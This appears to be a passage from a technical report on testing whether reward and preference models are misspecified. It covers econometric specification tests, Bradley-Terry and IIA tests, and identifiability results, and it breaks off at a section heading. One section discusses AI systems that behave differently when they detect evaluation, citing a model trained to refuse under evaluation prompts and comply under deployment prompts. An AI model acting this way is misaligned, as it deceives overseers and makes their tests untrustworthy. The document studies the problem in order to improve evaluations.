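These numbers apply to independent comparisons. Answers from the same rater tend to resemble each other, and a tester who ignores this will reject correct models too often.

### The range of estimates behind a J-statistic

Economists seldom report the test. In the sample Andrews and colleagues examined for *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, only three of the 22 papers with over-identified models gave a $J$-statistic or its p-value. They suggest that few economists expect their models to hold exactly, and if a model doesn't, passing the test shows only that the test lacked power. They recommend reporting $J$ anyway, because it also measures how far a researcher could move the estimate by emphasising some of the model's implications over others.

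In the caution example, comparing 0.5 with 0 gives a weight on caution of 1.5 when used alone, and comparing 1 with 0.5 gives 0.5, so a tester can move the estimate by emphasising one pair or the other. This usually costs some precision. Let $\hat\theta$ be the most precise estimate and $\hat\sigma$ its standard error. Andrews and colleagues prove that the estimates with a variance at most $1+\tau^2$ times the minimum fill the interval

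$$\hat\theta \pm \tau\sqrt{J}\,\hat\sigma$$

in large samples.

With 330 comparisons of each pair, $\hat\theta$ is about 0.99, $\hat\sigma$ is 0.098 and, leaving sampling noise aside, $\sqrt{J}$ is 3.1. A tester who accepts a variance 10% above the minimum ($\tau = 0.32$) can get any estimate from 0.90 to 1.09, and one who accepts twice the minimum variance can get any from 0.69 to 1.30. More data would not narrow these ranges, because $\sqrt{J}$ grows as fast as the standard error shrinks. The theorem only covers misspecification about as large as the sampling error, so the formula becomes less reliable as the sample grows.

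A second result is that, for any hypothesised value of $\theta$, the researcher can find weights that give a t-statistic of at least $\sqrt{J}$. The t-statistic is the number of standard errors between the estimate and the hypothesised value, so if $\sqrt{J}$ exceeds 1.96, a dishonest researcher can reject any value at the 5% level. This can happen even when the model passes the J-test, because with two degrees of freedom the test accepts a $\sqrt{J}$ of up to 2.45. Andrews and colleagues obtained J-statistics for ten specifications from six papers. Four had a $\sqrt{J}$ above 1.96, but the J-test rejected only one at the 5% level.

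Applied to an alignment test, the J-statistic would show outsiders how far a developer could have moved the fitted reward by choosing which comparisons to emphasise. It does not measure the effect of other choices, such as which questions to ask.

### Adding a term, and comparing two variances

A tester who suspects a particular error can look for it directly. In *Tests for Specification Errors in Classical Linear Least-Squares Regression Analysis*, Ramsey (1969) proposed adding powers of the fitted values to a regression and testing whether their coefficients are zero, which economists call the RESET test. If the original formula is right, these powers should add nothing useful to its predictions.

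The natural version of the test for a reward model adds the square of each answer's fitted reward. In the caution example, this means fitting $\theta x + \phi x^2$ and testing whether $\phi$ is zero. The larger model happens to be correct, with $\theta = 2$ and $\phi = -1$. The test needs about 270 comparisons of each pair instead of 330, because it checks for one kind of error instead of two. When the model has several features, squaring the fitted reward will not reliably reveal a missing one. If a tester scores medical answers on accuracy and politeness, and warnings are unrelated to both, the squared score will also be unrelated to warnings, so the tester would have to add warnings as a feature.

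White's 1982 paper on misspecified models also contains a test, the information matrix test. It checks whether the variance of the log-likelihood's slope equals its average curvature, as it should when the model is correct. For the Bradley-Terry model with a single weight, the variance minus the curvature is

$$\sum_k \rho_k\, d_k^2\,(p_k - q_k)(1 - 2q_k),$$

where $\rho_k$ is the share of comparisons on pair $k$ and $d_k$ is the difference in caution.

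This test barely detects the error in the caution example. The model is 5.7 percentage points too low for one half-unit step and 6.0 points too high for the other. Both steps have the same $d_k$ and $q_k$, so the formula weights their errors equally and the errors nearly cancel.

The test is better at detecting a wrong choice rule. Suppose people's true reward is linear, $4x$, but they answer at random in 20% of comparisons. The fitted model then predicts too little agreement on small differences and too much on large ones. The table shows how many comparisons of each pair each test needs for 80% power.

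| Test | Reward is curved | People answer at random 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| J-test | 330 | 350 |
| Added squared reward | 270 | never: it rejects 5% of the time |
| Information matrix test | over 400,000 | 280 |

The added square cannot detect the random answers because they affect the two half-unit steps equally. A tester who does not know which error to expect should therefore prefer the J-test, which needs only slightly more data than the best specialised test in either case.

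### Two estimates that should agree

Hausman (1978), in *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, turned the disagreement between estimation methods under a wrong model into a test. Take an estimate $\hat\theta_0$ that is as precise as possible if the model is right, and another estimate $\hat\theta_1$ that is less precise. The statistic is

$$H = \frac{(\hat\theta_1 - \hat\theta_0)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_1) - \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_0)},$$

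which follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom if the model is correct. The variances subtract because, under the null hypothesis, the precise estimate is uncorrelated with the difference between the two. If it were correlated, the tester could combine the two estimates into an even more precise one.

A tester can compare maximum likelihood with least squares on the log-odds, or a fit to all pairs with a fit to some of them. When the two estimates come from separate samples, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. In the caution example, fitting the levels 0, 0.5 and 1 gives a weight of 0.99, and fitting the levels 1, 1.5 and 2 gives −0.99. About 13 comparisons of each of the six pairs, or about 80 in all, are enough to detect the difference. Splitting the data works so well here because the reward changes direction exactly where the tester splits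 the data.

Hausman and McFadden (1984) applied the idea to IIA in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*. The tester fits the model to choices from the full menu, removes an option along with everyone who chose it, and fits the model again. If IIA holds, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance. In small samples, the estimated variance of the less precise fit can be smaller than the other's. The test statistic can then be negative, which leaves the tester without a usable result.

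The original method relies on options whose features differ from one person's menu to another, such as the price and length of each person's bus journey. If everyone sees the same menu and each option has its own free reward, deleting an option from the data leaves the odds between the others unchanged, so the test can never reject the model. The tester then has to remove the option from the menu and collect new choices. For example, when the options are "dog", "cat" and "feline", "dog" is twice as popular as "cat" on the full menu, but the two are equally popular once "feline" is removed. About 160 choices from each menu would be enough to detect this change.

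Such an experiment is easy to run on a chatbot. If the chatbot's choices violate IIA, a single Luce rule does not describe them, but this is not evidence that the chatbot is misaligned.

### Testing the Bradley-Terry model itself

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that the random gap between two answers' scores follows a logistic distribution, with an average equal to the difference in rewards and a scale of one. If the scale is the same for every pair, a tester cannot check that it is one, because it only sets the unit of reward.

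The logistic shape can be tested, but it is hard to distinguish from the alternatives. Suppose the gap follows a normal distribution, and people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. They then prefer A to C 85.3% of the time, whereas the Bradley-Terry model implies 84.5%. Detecting this difference takes about 35,000 comparisons of each pair. If all three preferences are exactly 70%, only 155 comparisons of each pair are enough to reject the model.

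Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, study how large a departure must be before any test can reliably detect it. Their method starts with a random walk over the items, which could be answers, chatbots or sports teams. From its current item, the walk picks an opponent at random and moves there if the opponent wins. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of time that the walk spends at item $i$ in the long run, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that $i$ beats $j$. The Bradley-Terry model holds exactly when

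$$P_{ij}(\pi_i + \pi_j) = \pi_i$$

for every pair compared, in both orders. The test adds up the squared errors in this equation, with a correction for sampling noise, and rejects the model if the total is too large. The correction requires at least two comparisons of each pair.

In the earlier example with three preferences of 70%, the walk spends 54% of its time at the full answer, 29% at the short one and 18% at the refusal. For the full answer against the short one, the left side is 0.7 × 0.82 = 0.58 and the right side is 0.54. The size of the error is 0.038 for every pair.

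Makur and Singh measure a departure roughly by the typical error in the win probabilities of the closest Bradley-Terry model. With $n$ items and $k$ comparisons of each pair, the smallest departure that a test can reliably detect in the worst case is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}.$$

Quadrupling either the number of items or the number of comparisons per pair halves it. Repeating comparisons takes fewer comparisons in total, because quadrupling the number of items multiplies the number of pairs by about 16.

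The gain from extra items also depends on where the errors are. To prove that no test can beat this rate, Makur and Singh construct a case in which each item has one opponent against which its win probability is off by $\eta$. The typical error over all pairs falls as the number of items grows, but detecting the errors still takes a number of repeats proportional to $1/\eta^2$. This matches their simulations with 12 comparisons of each pair and 32 to 128 items, where the value of $\eta$ at which the test became reliable hardly depended on the number of items.

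These guarantees depend on the comparison graph, which links items the tester has compared. The graph must be connected without bottlenecks, each item must be compared with roughly the same number of others, and the tester must choose the graph before seeing any results. A random graph that compares each item with a few multiples of $\log n$ others can be enough, although the guarantee is then slightly weaker. The proof that no test can do better applies only when the tester compares every pair. Whatever the graph, the test does not check pairs that were never compared.

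The theory applies to very large datasets. With $n$ items, the sharpest guarantee, as stated, requires some item to have at least $(\log n)^4$ opponents. For 1,000 items that is about 2,300 opponents, more than there are items. Makur and Singh therefore set the rejection threshold from data, in two ways. The first is to simulate many Bradley-Terry models and take the 95th percentile of the test statistic. The second is to reshuffle the real results. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is as likely as the reverse cycle, so this method repeatedly finds cycles in the data, reverses them and recomputes the statistic. The two thresholds agreed closely in their experiments.

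For eight national cricket teams, the test rejected the model in most of the periods examined between 1999 and 2017, partly because teams do better at home. For 15 American football teams from 2001 to 2016, the model fitted well over a few recent seasons but not over many, as one would expect if teams improve and decline. A tester could run the same test on a chatbot leaderboard, where the order in which people see two answers would correspond to home advantage, and updates to the chatbots would correspond to changes in the teams.

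Makur and Singh show that a small departure from the model, proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, is enough for the random walk to rank two items in the opposite order from their average win rates. For a fixed number of repeats, the smallest detectable departure shrinks at the same rate, so a tester may not be able to rule out such a reversal. Maximum likelihood avoids this reversal when all pairs are equally common, because it then ranks items by win rate.

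### Tests that assume no formula

Unlike the tests so far, Afriat's theorem (1967) assumes neither a choice rule nor a form for the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses it to test whether an unfamiliar radar is optimising anything, using only the radar's responses to a drone's manoeuvres. The economic version tests whether some utility function, in which more of any good is always better, could explain all the purchases of a buyer with a budget.

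Suppose an AI shopping assistant has \$12 to spend on coffee and tea.

| Price of coffee | Price of tea | Coffee bought | Tea bought | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1 | \$2 | 2 | 5 | \$9 |
| \$2 | \$1 | 5 | 2 | \$9 |

On the first day the assistant could have bought the second day's basket and had \$3 left for more, so it must value the first basket more highly. The second day's purchase implies the opposite, so no utility function of this kind can explain both purchases.

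The general rule, called the generalized axiom of revealed preference, forbids such contradictions in cycles of any length. Afriat proved that purchases obey it exactly when the tester can find a utility level $\phi_k$ and a positive number $\lambda_k$ for each purchase $k$ such that

$$\phi_s - \phi_k \le \lambda_k\,\alpha_k'(\beta_s - \beta_k)$$

for every two purchases $s$ and $k$, where $\alpha_k$ lists the prices and $\beta_k$ the quantities. In the example, the inequalities require the second basket's utility to be at least $3\lambda_1$ below the first's, and the first's to be at least $3\lambda_2$ below the second's, which is impossible. For $N$ purchases, a computer checks about $N^2$ inequalities in $2N$ unknowns by linear programming.

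Economists often measure how severe the violations are instead of treating any violation as a failure. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction of each budget that the tester can treat as available without the choices contradicting each other. The assistant scores 0.75 because its choices on the two days stop contradicting each other when each budget is cut to \$9.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran this kind of test on an early GPT model. The model divided budgets between options in four settings: risky investments, payments over time, sharing with another person, and food. Its choices were largely consistent, more so than those of human subjects in a parallel experiment, but its consistency scores depended on how the researchers worded the choices. High scores show that some utility function fits the choices, but a selfish assistant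 and a helpful one could both score perfectly.

Because the test assumes no formula for the reward, it can miss errors in a particular reward model. In the caution example, people have a consistent reward, so a consistency test would correctly find no violation, but it would not reject the tester's straight line. Afriat's theorem also requires goods that people always want more of, and warnings don't meet that condition. It treats each purchase as an exact optimum, so someone who follows the logistic rule may violate it by chance. Krishnamurthy describes a statistical version for responses that the analyst measures with noise.

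### A robot that lowers its confidence

AI researchers have developed their own ways to detect a missing feature. In Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, a robot learns how to carry a cup from a person who guides its arm. The robot assumes that the person has a cost function $C_\theta$, a weighted sum of known features, and moves the arm along a path $x$ with probability

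$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta C_\theta(x)}.$$

This is the Boltzmann model, where $\beta$ measures the person's reliability. Earlier methods usually fixed $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with $\theta$. They fix the length of $\theta$ at one because a longer $\theta$ would have the same effect as a higher $\beta$. If some $\theta$ explains the demonstration, the robot assigns high probability to that $\theta$ and to a high $\beta$. If none does, the demonstration looks random under every $\theta$, so the robot estimates a low $\beta$. It can then stop and ask for help, or ignore the demonstration.

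The robot's reward model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. In one simulated demonstration, the aim was to keep the cup away from the person's body, which the model had no feature for. The inferred probability was spread almost evenly over all weights and concentrated at the lowest values of $\beta$. In a separate experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm from a cupboard shelf to a table, past the laptop. When they tried to avoid the laptop, which the model did have a feature for, a single demonstration could give the correct weights with a high $\beta$. Combining the demonstrations from all 12 people gave a slightly lower $\beta$ because some were imperfect.

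Bobu and colleagues also consider a person who pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot works out the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and estimates

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)},$$

where $u$ is the actual push, $k$ is its number of dimensions and $\lambda$ is the cost of effort. If the person pushes with a force of 5 when 4 would have been enough, the difference in the bracket is 9. If 1 would have been enough, it is 24, and the robot's confidence is 2.7 times lower. The robot then learns less from the push. In one example, a person tried to keep the cup upright, but the robot knew only about distance from the table. With a fixed $\beta$ it learned a false preference about the table and its path oscillated. With an estimated $\beta$ it mostly ignored the pushes, although it still did not learn to keep the cup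 upright.

The main weakness is that either a missing feature or a careless person can produce a low $\beta$. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with many features may mistake misspecification for slight noise, and that it would then need much more varied input to detect the misspecification. They tested only motion tasks with a few features.

For the same reason, the method is unlikely to detect a curved reward. In the caution example, it would split the fitted weight into a direction and a confidence. On the levels 0, 0.5 and 1, the confidence would be 0.99, the same as if people had a straight-line reward with that weight. On all five levels, it would be close to zero. This is a useful warning, but people who did not care about caution would produce the same value.

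### Auditing a reward model under perturbations

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether realistic changes to a prompt or an answer, such as typos or a different format, make reward models for language models less confident in the answer that people preferred. It measures confidence as $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers.

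The auditor calculates the confidence for each pair before and after the change. The null hypothesis is that the average difference is zero, and the alternative is that confidence falls. If the change has no systematic effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the auditor flips the signs at random many times to see how large an average can arise by chance. The auditor repeats this test for ten kinds of change and applies a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported problems.

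A reward model fails if the fall in confidence is statistically significant and its effect size exceeds a margin that the user sets. The effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls, so the margin is measured in standard deviations, not percentage points. Suppose confidence falls by an average of 2 points with a standard deviation of 2 in one model, and by an average of 20 points with a standard deviation of 40 in another. The effect sizes are 1 and 0.5. With a margin of 0.8 and enough data, the first model fails and the second passes, even though the second model's average fall is ten times larger.

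A pass is also only a certificate of non-detection, so a small sample makes it easier to get.

The audit can find a reward model that reacts to things people do not care about, a fault that accuracy on clean data can hide. It does not test the Bradley-Terry formula, because it uses that formula to compute the confidence. It also does not test the shape of the reward. In the caution example, a typo does not change the amount of caution in an answer, so the reward $0.994x$ gives the same score with or without the typo. That reward would pass the audit perfectly and still give its highest score to an answer with a warning in every sentence.

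## Misspecification that no specification test can find

A specification test can only find an error that changes something the tester observes by enough to stand out from noise. Sarfati and Vilfort (2026) point out in *Integrating Diagnostic Checks into Estimation* that such checks can reveal only statistical misspecification, a mismatch between the model and the distribution of the data. A reward model can therefore pass every test in the previous section and still be badly wrong.

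### No implications left over

If the tester in the caution example compares only levels 0 and 1, a weight of 1 fits people's choices exactly, and the J-statistic is zero. It would also be zero if people preferred level 1 in 20% or 90% of comparisons, because the tester would then fit a weight of −1.39 or 2.20. This model is just-identified, meaning it has exactly as many free parameters as observable implications, so no data can reject it.

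The same counting applies when every answer has its own free reward. If the tester compares the full answer with the short one and the short one with the refusal, two reward differences can match any two shares, so there is nothing to test. If the tester also compares the full answer with the refusal, the first two differences predict the third share, which gives one implication to check. With ten answers, nine pairs that connect them all leave nothing to test, while all 45 pairs give 36 implications.

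Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, extend the idea to menus of any size. They represent each option and each menu as a point, and draw a line from each option to every menu that contains it. If the lines form no closed loop, every set of choice probabilities satisfies IIA, so testing for it is meaningless. When all the points are connected, a loop exists exactly when there are at least as many lines as points. A single menu of "dog", "cat" and "feline" has three lines and four points, so an analyst who sees only that menu cannot discover a violation. Adding a menu of "dog" and "cat" brings the total to five lines and five points, which creates one loop and therefore one condition to test.

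A tester can also use up the leftover implications while repairing a model. After rejecting a straight line on the levels 0, 0.5 and 1, the tester might add a squared term. A quadratic can match any rewards at three levels, and the one remaining implication concerns the logistic rule, so the tester can no longer check the shape of the reward. A reward that agreed with the quadratic at those levels and then kept rising would fit just as well.

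Andrews and colleagues give an economic example in which the problem is who responds to an experiment. In a chatbot version, a developer wants to know the average effect of warnings on user satisfaction and invites a random half of users to switch warnings on. Of the invited users, 40% switch them on, and nobody else has them. Satisfaction is 0.8 points higher among the invited users, so if warnings affect everyone equally, the effect is 0.8/0.4, or 2 points. But people who accept the invitation probably like warnings more than most. If warnings would lower satisfaction by one point for each of the other 60%, the true average effect is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. The data can't contradict the estimate of 2, because one random invitation gives only one equation for one unknown.

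### Rewards and biases that explain the same behaviour

More observations of the same person do not always help, because the tester has to infer both what people want and how they act on it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the model of how a person acts on a reward a planner. Even if the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, whatever that policy is, every possible reward has some planner that would produce it. The proof is short, because one planner produces that policy whatever the reward is.

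Someone who smokes every day might have any of these combinations.

| What the person wants | How the person acts on it |
|---|---|
| To be healthy | Plans badly and gives in to cravings |
| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed routine |
| Each cigarette, at the moment of smoking it | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid each cigarette | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

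An AI with no information about which reward is right could do a lot of harm. If it must choose between two actions, with rewards between −1 and 1, it can lose at most 2 by choosing the wrong one. Choosing at random cuts the worst expected loss to 1, and no policy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that extends this to sequences of decisions. It states that for any policy, there is a reward under which the AI's loss is at least half the largest possible.

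Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A program for any pair that fits needs only a few more lines to compute the person's policy and rewrite it as one of the last three rows of the table, so those rows are almost as simple as the simplest explanation. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back also adds almost no length. These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

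Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is much more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. For example, it would have to include the fact that an irrelevant number can sway how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine. The evidence for this conjecture is that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple rule for making them.

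The argument applies only if the planner can be almost anything, and alignment testers never allow that. For example, they assume the logistic rule $P(i \succ j) = \sigma(\beta(r_i - r_j))$ with a positive $\beta$. In the caution example, a reward of $x^2 - 2x$ with $\beta = -1$ gives the same choices on every menu as $2x - x^2$ with $\beta = 1$, and only the assumption that $\beta$ is positive rules it out. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They do not object to making one, but argue that it cannot be inferred from observed behaviour.

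It is implausible that people choose what they like least, but their choices are harder to interpret when a bias and a preference are both plausible explanations. Suppose 40% of people reject a full answer about a drug dose because it alarms them. Their choices fit both explanations, so the tester has to decide whether to respect the alarm or discount it. One remedy is to ask people, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions can change what people report about their own values. Another is to learn the behaviour model in a separate step from the reward, but Skalse and Abate report that the researchers who tried this had significant practical difficulties.

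### When behaviour does reveal the reward

Suppose the tester does know how people choose. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume the causal entropy model. The tester knows the environment, the discount rate $\gamma$ and the weight $\lambda$ on the bonus for unpredictable behaviour. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward makes $\pi$ the best policy and $v(s)$ the value of being in state $s$:

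$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ after action $a$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers, and the policy provides only $n(k-1)$. The other $n$ are free, one for each value of $v$.

The formula gives every policy of this kind a reward that explains it perfectly, so a specification test that uses behaviour from a single environment can never show that the causal entropy model is wrong.

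Observing choices made under the same reward in a second setting can rule out other rewards that fit the first. In the earlier example of a course that brings −8 at first and 10 one step later, any immediate reward $a$ and later reward $b$ with $a + 0.9b = 1$ would explain the choices of a person with a discount rate of 0.9. Another person with the same reward but a discount rate of 0.8 values the course at 0 and takes it half the time, which adds the equation $a + 0.8b = 0$. The only solution to both equations is $a = -8$ and $b = 10$. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that observing choices under two discount rates, or in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, determines the reward up to a constant.

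The discount rates in the two settings need to differ substantially. An error of 0.05 in one of the measured log-odds changes the estimated payoff by 0.5 when the rates are 0.9 and 0.8, but by 5 when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

The tester also has to be right about both people's discount rates. If the tester believes the second rate is 0.81, the solution becomes $a = -9$ and $b = 11.1$, which still fits both people perfectly because two equations can always determine two unknowns. A third person with a discount rate of 0.7 would provide a check, because that person would take the course 27% of the time, whereas the wrong solution predicts 23%.

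Restricting the reward can also help identify it. If the reward depends only on the state, one environment may be enough, and the restriction is testable because many policies are not consistent with any such reward. If a task has a deadline and its reward stays constant over time, the change in people's behaviour as the deadline approaches can reveal the reward. Skalse and Abate instead let the reward depend on the next state as well. This leaves up to $n^2k$ numbers to recover, and two environments do not provide enough equations.

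### Behaviour that changes outside the test

An AI might choose a caution of 1 whenever a prompt looks like a test, and 2 otherwise. A reward fitted to its test choices could pass every specification test, because those choices would follow from the reward. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026; also titled *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*) studies this problem.

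In the paper, an alignment hypothesis is a complete account of how a system behaves in every possible interaction. A hypothesis is verifiable under a test if no other hypothesis would give the same distribution of test data. A system is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on some signal that is correlated with being tested. The main theorem has three premises:

1. The tester observes behaviour only on a finite set of interactions.
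2. The possible hypotheses include ones in which behaviour depends on the signal.
3. At least two hypotheses agree on everything in the test and differ outside it.

Those two hypotheses assign the same probability to every response in the test, and therefore to every possible dataset, so no analysis of the test data can distinguish them.

The first premise holds for practically every test. The argument depends almost entirely on the third, which is close to the conclusion itself. The proof never uses the second, so the result applies equally to a thermostat that an engineer has checked at twenty temperatures. Evaluation awareness matters because it gives a reason to expect the system to behave differently outside the test. The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because a tester can certify a system by excluding the harmful hypotheses with enough confidence, without narrowing the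 rest to one. A random sample of real use can exclude them statistically if the system behaves the same way when it is being tested.

How much worse the system could behave in use depends on how well it can recognise a test. Santos-Grueiro derives the bound

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}.$$

$V$ is the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any kind of action, and $I(Z;R)$ is the information that the system's observations $Z$ carry about which setting, $R$, it is in. Suppose tests and real use are equally common and a single cue identifies the setting correctly 60% of the time. The information is then 0.02 and the bound on $V$ is 0.20, so a system that did harm in 1% of test cases could do so in at most 21% of real ones. If the cue is right 90% of the time, the bound is 0.86, which offers little reassurance. Making tests look like real use therefore limits how much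 more often a passing system can do harm in use than it did in tests.

Current models do seem to pick up such cues, but a model that suspected a test everywhere, including in real use, would gain no information from its suspicion. It matters more whether suspicion changes behaviour. In Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 (quoted in a LessWrong post by cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how large the changes were, or whether they made the model look better or worse. Developers can also monitor a system in real use, but pre-deployment tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) indicate that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible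 are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Santos-Grueiro's demonstrations show that the gap between tests and real use can be large. In the first, an agent had to cross a bridge over lava in a simulated grid, and every test layout had guardrails. A robust agent failed in 0.009% of test episodes, and an agent that took shortcuts when guardrails were sparse failed in 0.008%. When only half the layouts had guardrails, the robust agent failed in 0.024% of episodes and the other agent in 48%. In the second, Santos-Grueiro trained the language model Llama-3.2-3B to output a refusal label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and a compliance label when it announced deployment. The model did so every time on new questions.

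Both systems were built to switch behavior, so they are evidence that such systems can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. The language model also stopped switching reliably when its system prompts were reworded. It gave no valid label two-thirds of the time and refused about as often under deployment prompts (35%) as under evaluation prompts (32%). Santos-Grueiro takes this as a further reason to doubt what tests reveal, but it also means that anyone who varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong.

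### Errors that are too small to detect but large enough to matter

Even when an error affects the data, a test can easily miss it. Economists study this using local misspecification, in which the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the sample size $n$ grows. Sampling noise shrinks at the same rate, so the bias remains comparable in size to the noise at any sample size.

Suppose people's reward for caution is $1.25x - 0.25x^2$, which is much closer to a straight line than the previous reward. The tester makes 100 comparisons of each pair from the levels 0, 0.5 and 1, and fits $\theta x$. The estimate of $\theta$ converges to 1.00 with a standard error of 0.18, and the fitted probabilities are off by at most 1.5 percentage points. The J-test rejects the model 6% of the time, barely more often than it would reject a correct one.

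The tester then uses the weight to predict how much people would gain if caution rose from 1 to 2. The prediction is about 1, but the true gain is 0.5. The 95% confidence interval contains the true gain only 20% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons of each pair and a tenth of the curvature, both percentages would be the same. With the original curvature, the tester would need about 5,200 comparisons of each pair to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

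Testing IIA is even harder, because a violation could occur on any menu. Seshadri and Ugander study the best possible test for the violation that is hardest to detect. Let $\delta$ be the size of the violation, measured as the largest difference between any event's true probability and its probability under the closest model that satisfies IIA. The table shows how the minimum number of choices the test needs grows with the number of options $n$.

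| Menus in the test | Choices needed grow at least in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Every possible menu | $\sqrt{n\,2^n}\,/\,\big((\log n)^{5/2}\,\delta^2\big)$ |
| Every pair | $n/\delta^2$ |
| Pairs that form one big loop | $1/(n^2\delta^2)$ |

If a test must cover every possible menu, the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of options, so a general test of IIA is impractical for more than a modest number of options. These results are lower bounds with unknown constants, so they don't give a specific sample size, and there may be no test that achieves them. For pairs, the Makur and Singh test from the previous section appears to come close, because its detection limit also implies a total number of comparisons proportional to $n/\delta^2$, although the two results measure violations differently.

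The tests that economists use for menus in practice do worse. Seshadri and Ugander describe simulation studies of the standard ones, including the Hausman-McFadden test. Some tests often rejected data that satisfied IIA, even in extremely large samples, and often accepted data that violated it. Passing or failing such a test is therefore weak evidence about whether IIA holds.

### Rejection without importance

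With enough data, specification tests have the opposite problem and can reject reward models over errors too small to matter. No simple formula describes human preferences exactly, so with a large enough sample, a test will reject any reward model that has implications left to test. Suppose people's reward is $1.01x - 0.01x^2$. With 3.3 million comparisons of each pair, a tester has an 80% chance of rejecting a straight-line reward model. But the model's predicted gain from raising caution from 1 to 2 is wrong by only 0.02, which makes no difference to a certificate with a tolerance of 0.5. In the example with 100 comparisons, the J-test nearly always accepted a model with an error 25 times as large.

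A tester who uses the size of the misfit instead of the test's verdict gets only a lower bound on the error. Andrews and colleagues show why by supposing that a researcher assumes some upper limit $d^2$ on the total squared error. If $d^2$ is smaller than the J-statistic, no parameter value satisfies the assumption, so the data rule it out. Every larger limit is consistent with the data.

In the earlier example with a stock reply, the best line missed the three known log-odds by a total squared error of 0.04, so the data rule out any total below that. The actual total was 2.13, but it could have been 200 if the log-odds at caution levels 0 and 2 had been far enough from the line. In the just-identified test with levels 0 and 1, the lower limit is zero, so the data don't limit the size of the error at all. An upper limit has to come from outside the data, such as from knowledge of how strongly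 people can feel about warnings.

### Choosing a model after a test

Testers often use a specification test to decide what to report. In the example with a reward of $1.25x - 0.25x^2$ and 100 comparisons of each pair, a tester might fit the straight line, then add a squared term and keep it only if it is significant at the 5% level.

The test will detect the curvature about 7% of the time. To be significant, the estimated curvature has to be at least 1.14 in either direction, more than four times its true size. The tester then usually reports that raising caution from 1 to 2 would make people worse off by about 1.3 or more. In the other 93% of cases, the tester reports a gain of about 1, with a margin of error of 0.35. The procedure rarely reports anything near the true gain of 0.5. A tester who always included the squared term would get the right answer on average, with a typical 95% interval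 from −1.8 to 2.8. That interval is wide because the three tested levels provide little information about a fourth, and the preliminary test hides this uncertainty.

Reporting an estimate only when a check passes can also distort the estimate if it is correlated with the check. When the model is correct and the estimate is as precise as possible, the two are uncorrelated in large samples, for the same reason that the variances subtract in Hausman's test. Maximum likelihood estimates then avoid this distortion, but many simpler estimates do not.

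For those, Sarfati and Vilfort propose subtracting the part of the estimate that the check predicts:

$$\hat c_R = \hat c - \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat c, \hat\gamma)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\gamma)}\,\hat\gamma,$$

where $\hat c$ is the original estimate and $\hat\gamma$ is a check that should be zero if the model is right. Suppose a developer randomly gives users an old or a new chatbot and finds that satisfaction is 3 points higher with the new one. By chance, the users of the new chatbot are 2 years older on average, and satisfaction rises by 0.5 points with each year of age. The adjusted difference is 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 points. In large samples, its distribution is the same whether or not the developer requires the ages to be balanced before reporting it.

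The adjustment also makes the estimate more precise when the model is correct. In a randomised trial whose balance checks had all passed comfortably, Sarfati and Vilfort found that it increased precision by as much as a sample about 10% larger would have. They also prove that it minimises the worst-case bias from local misspecification of a given size among linear adjustments of this kind. It cannot remove a bias that leaves the check unchanged, and a just-identified model has no extra implication to build a check from.

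## Certificates that allow for a wrong model

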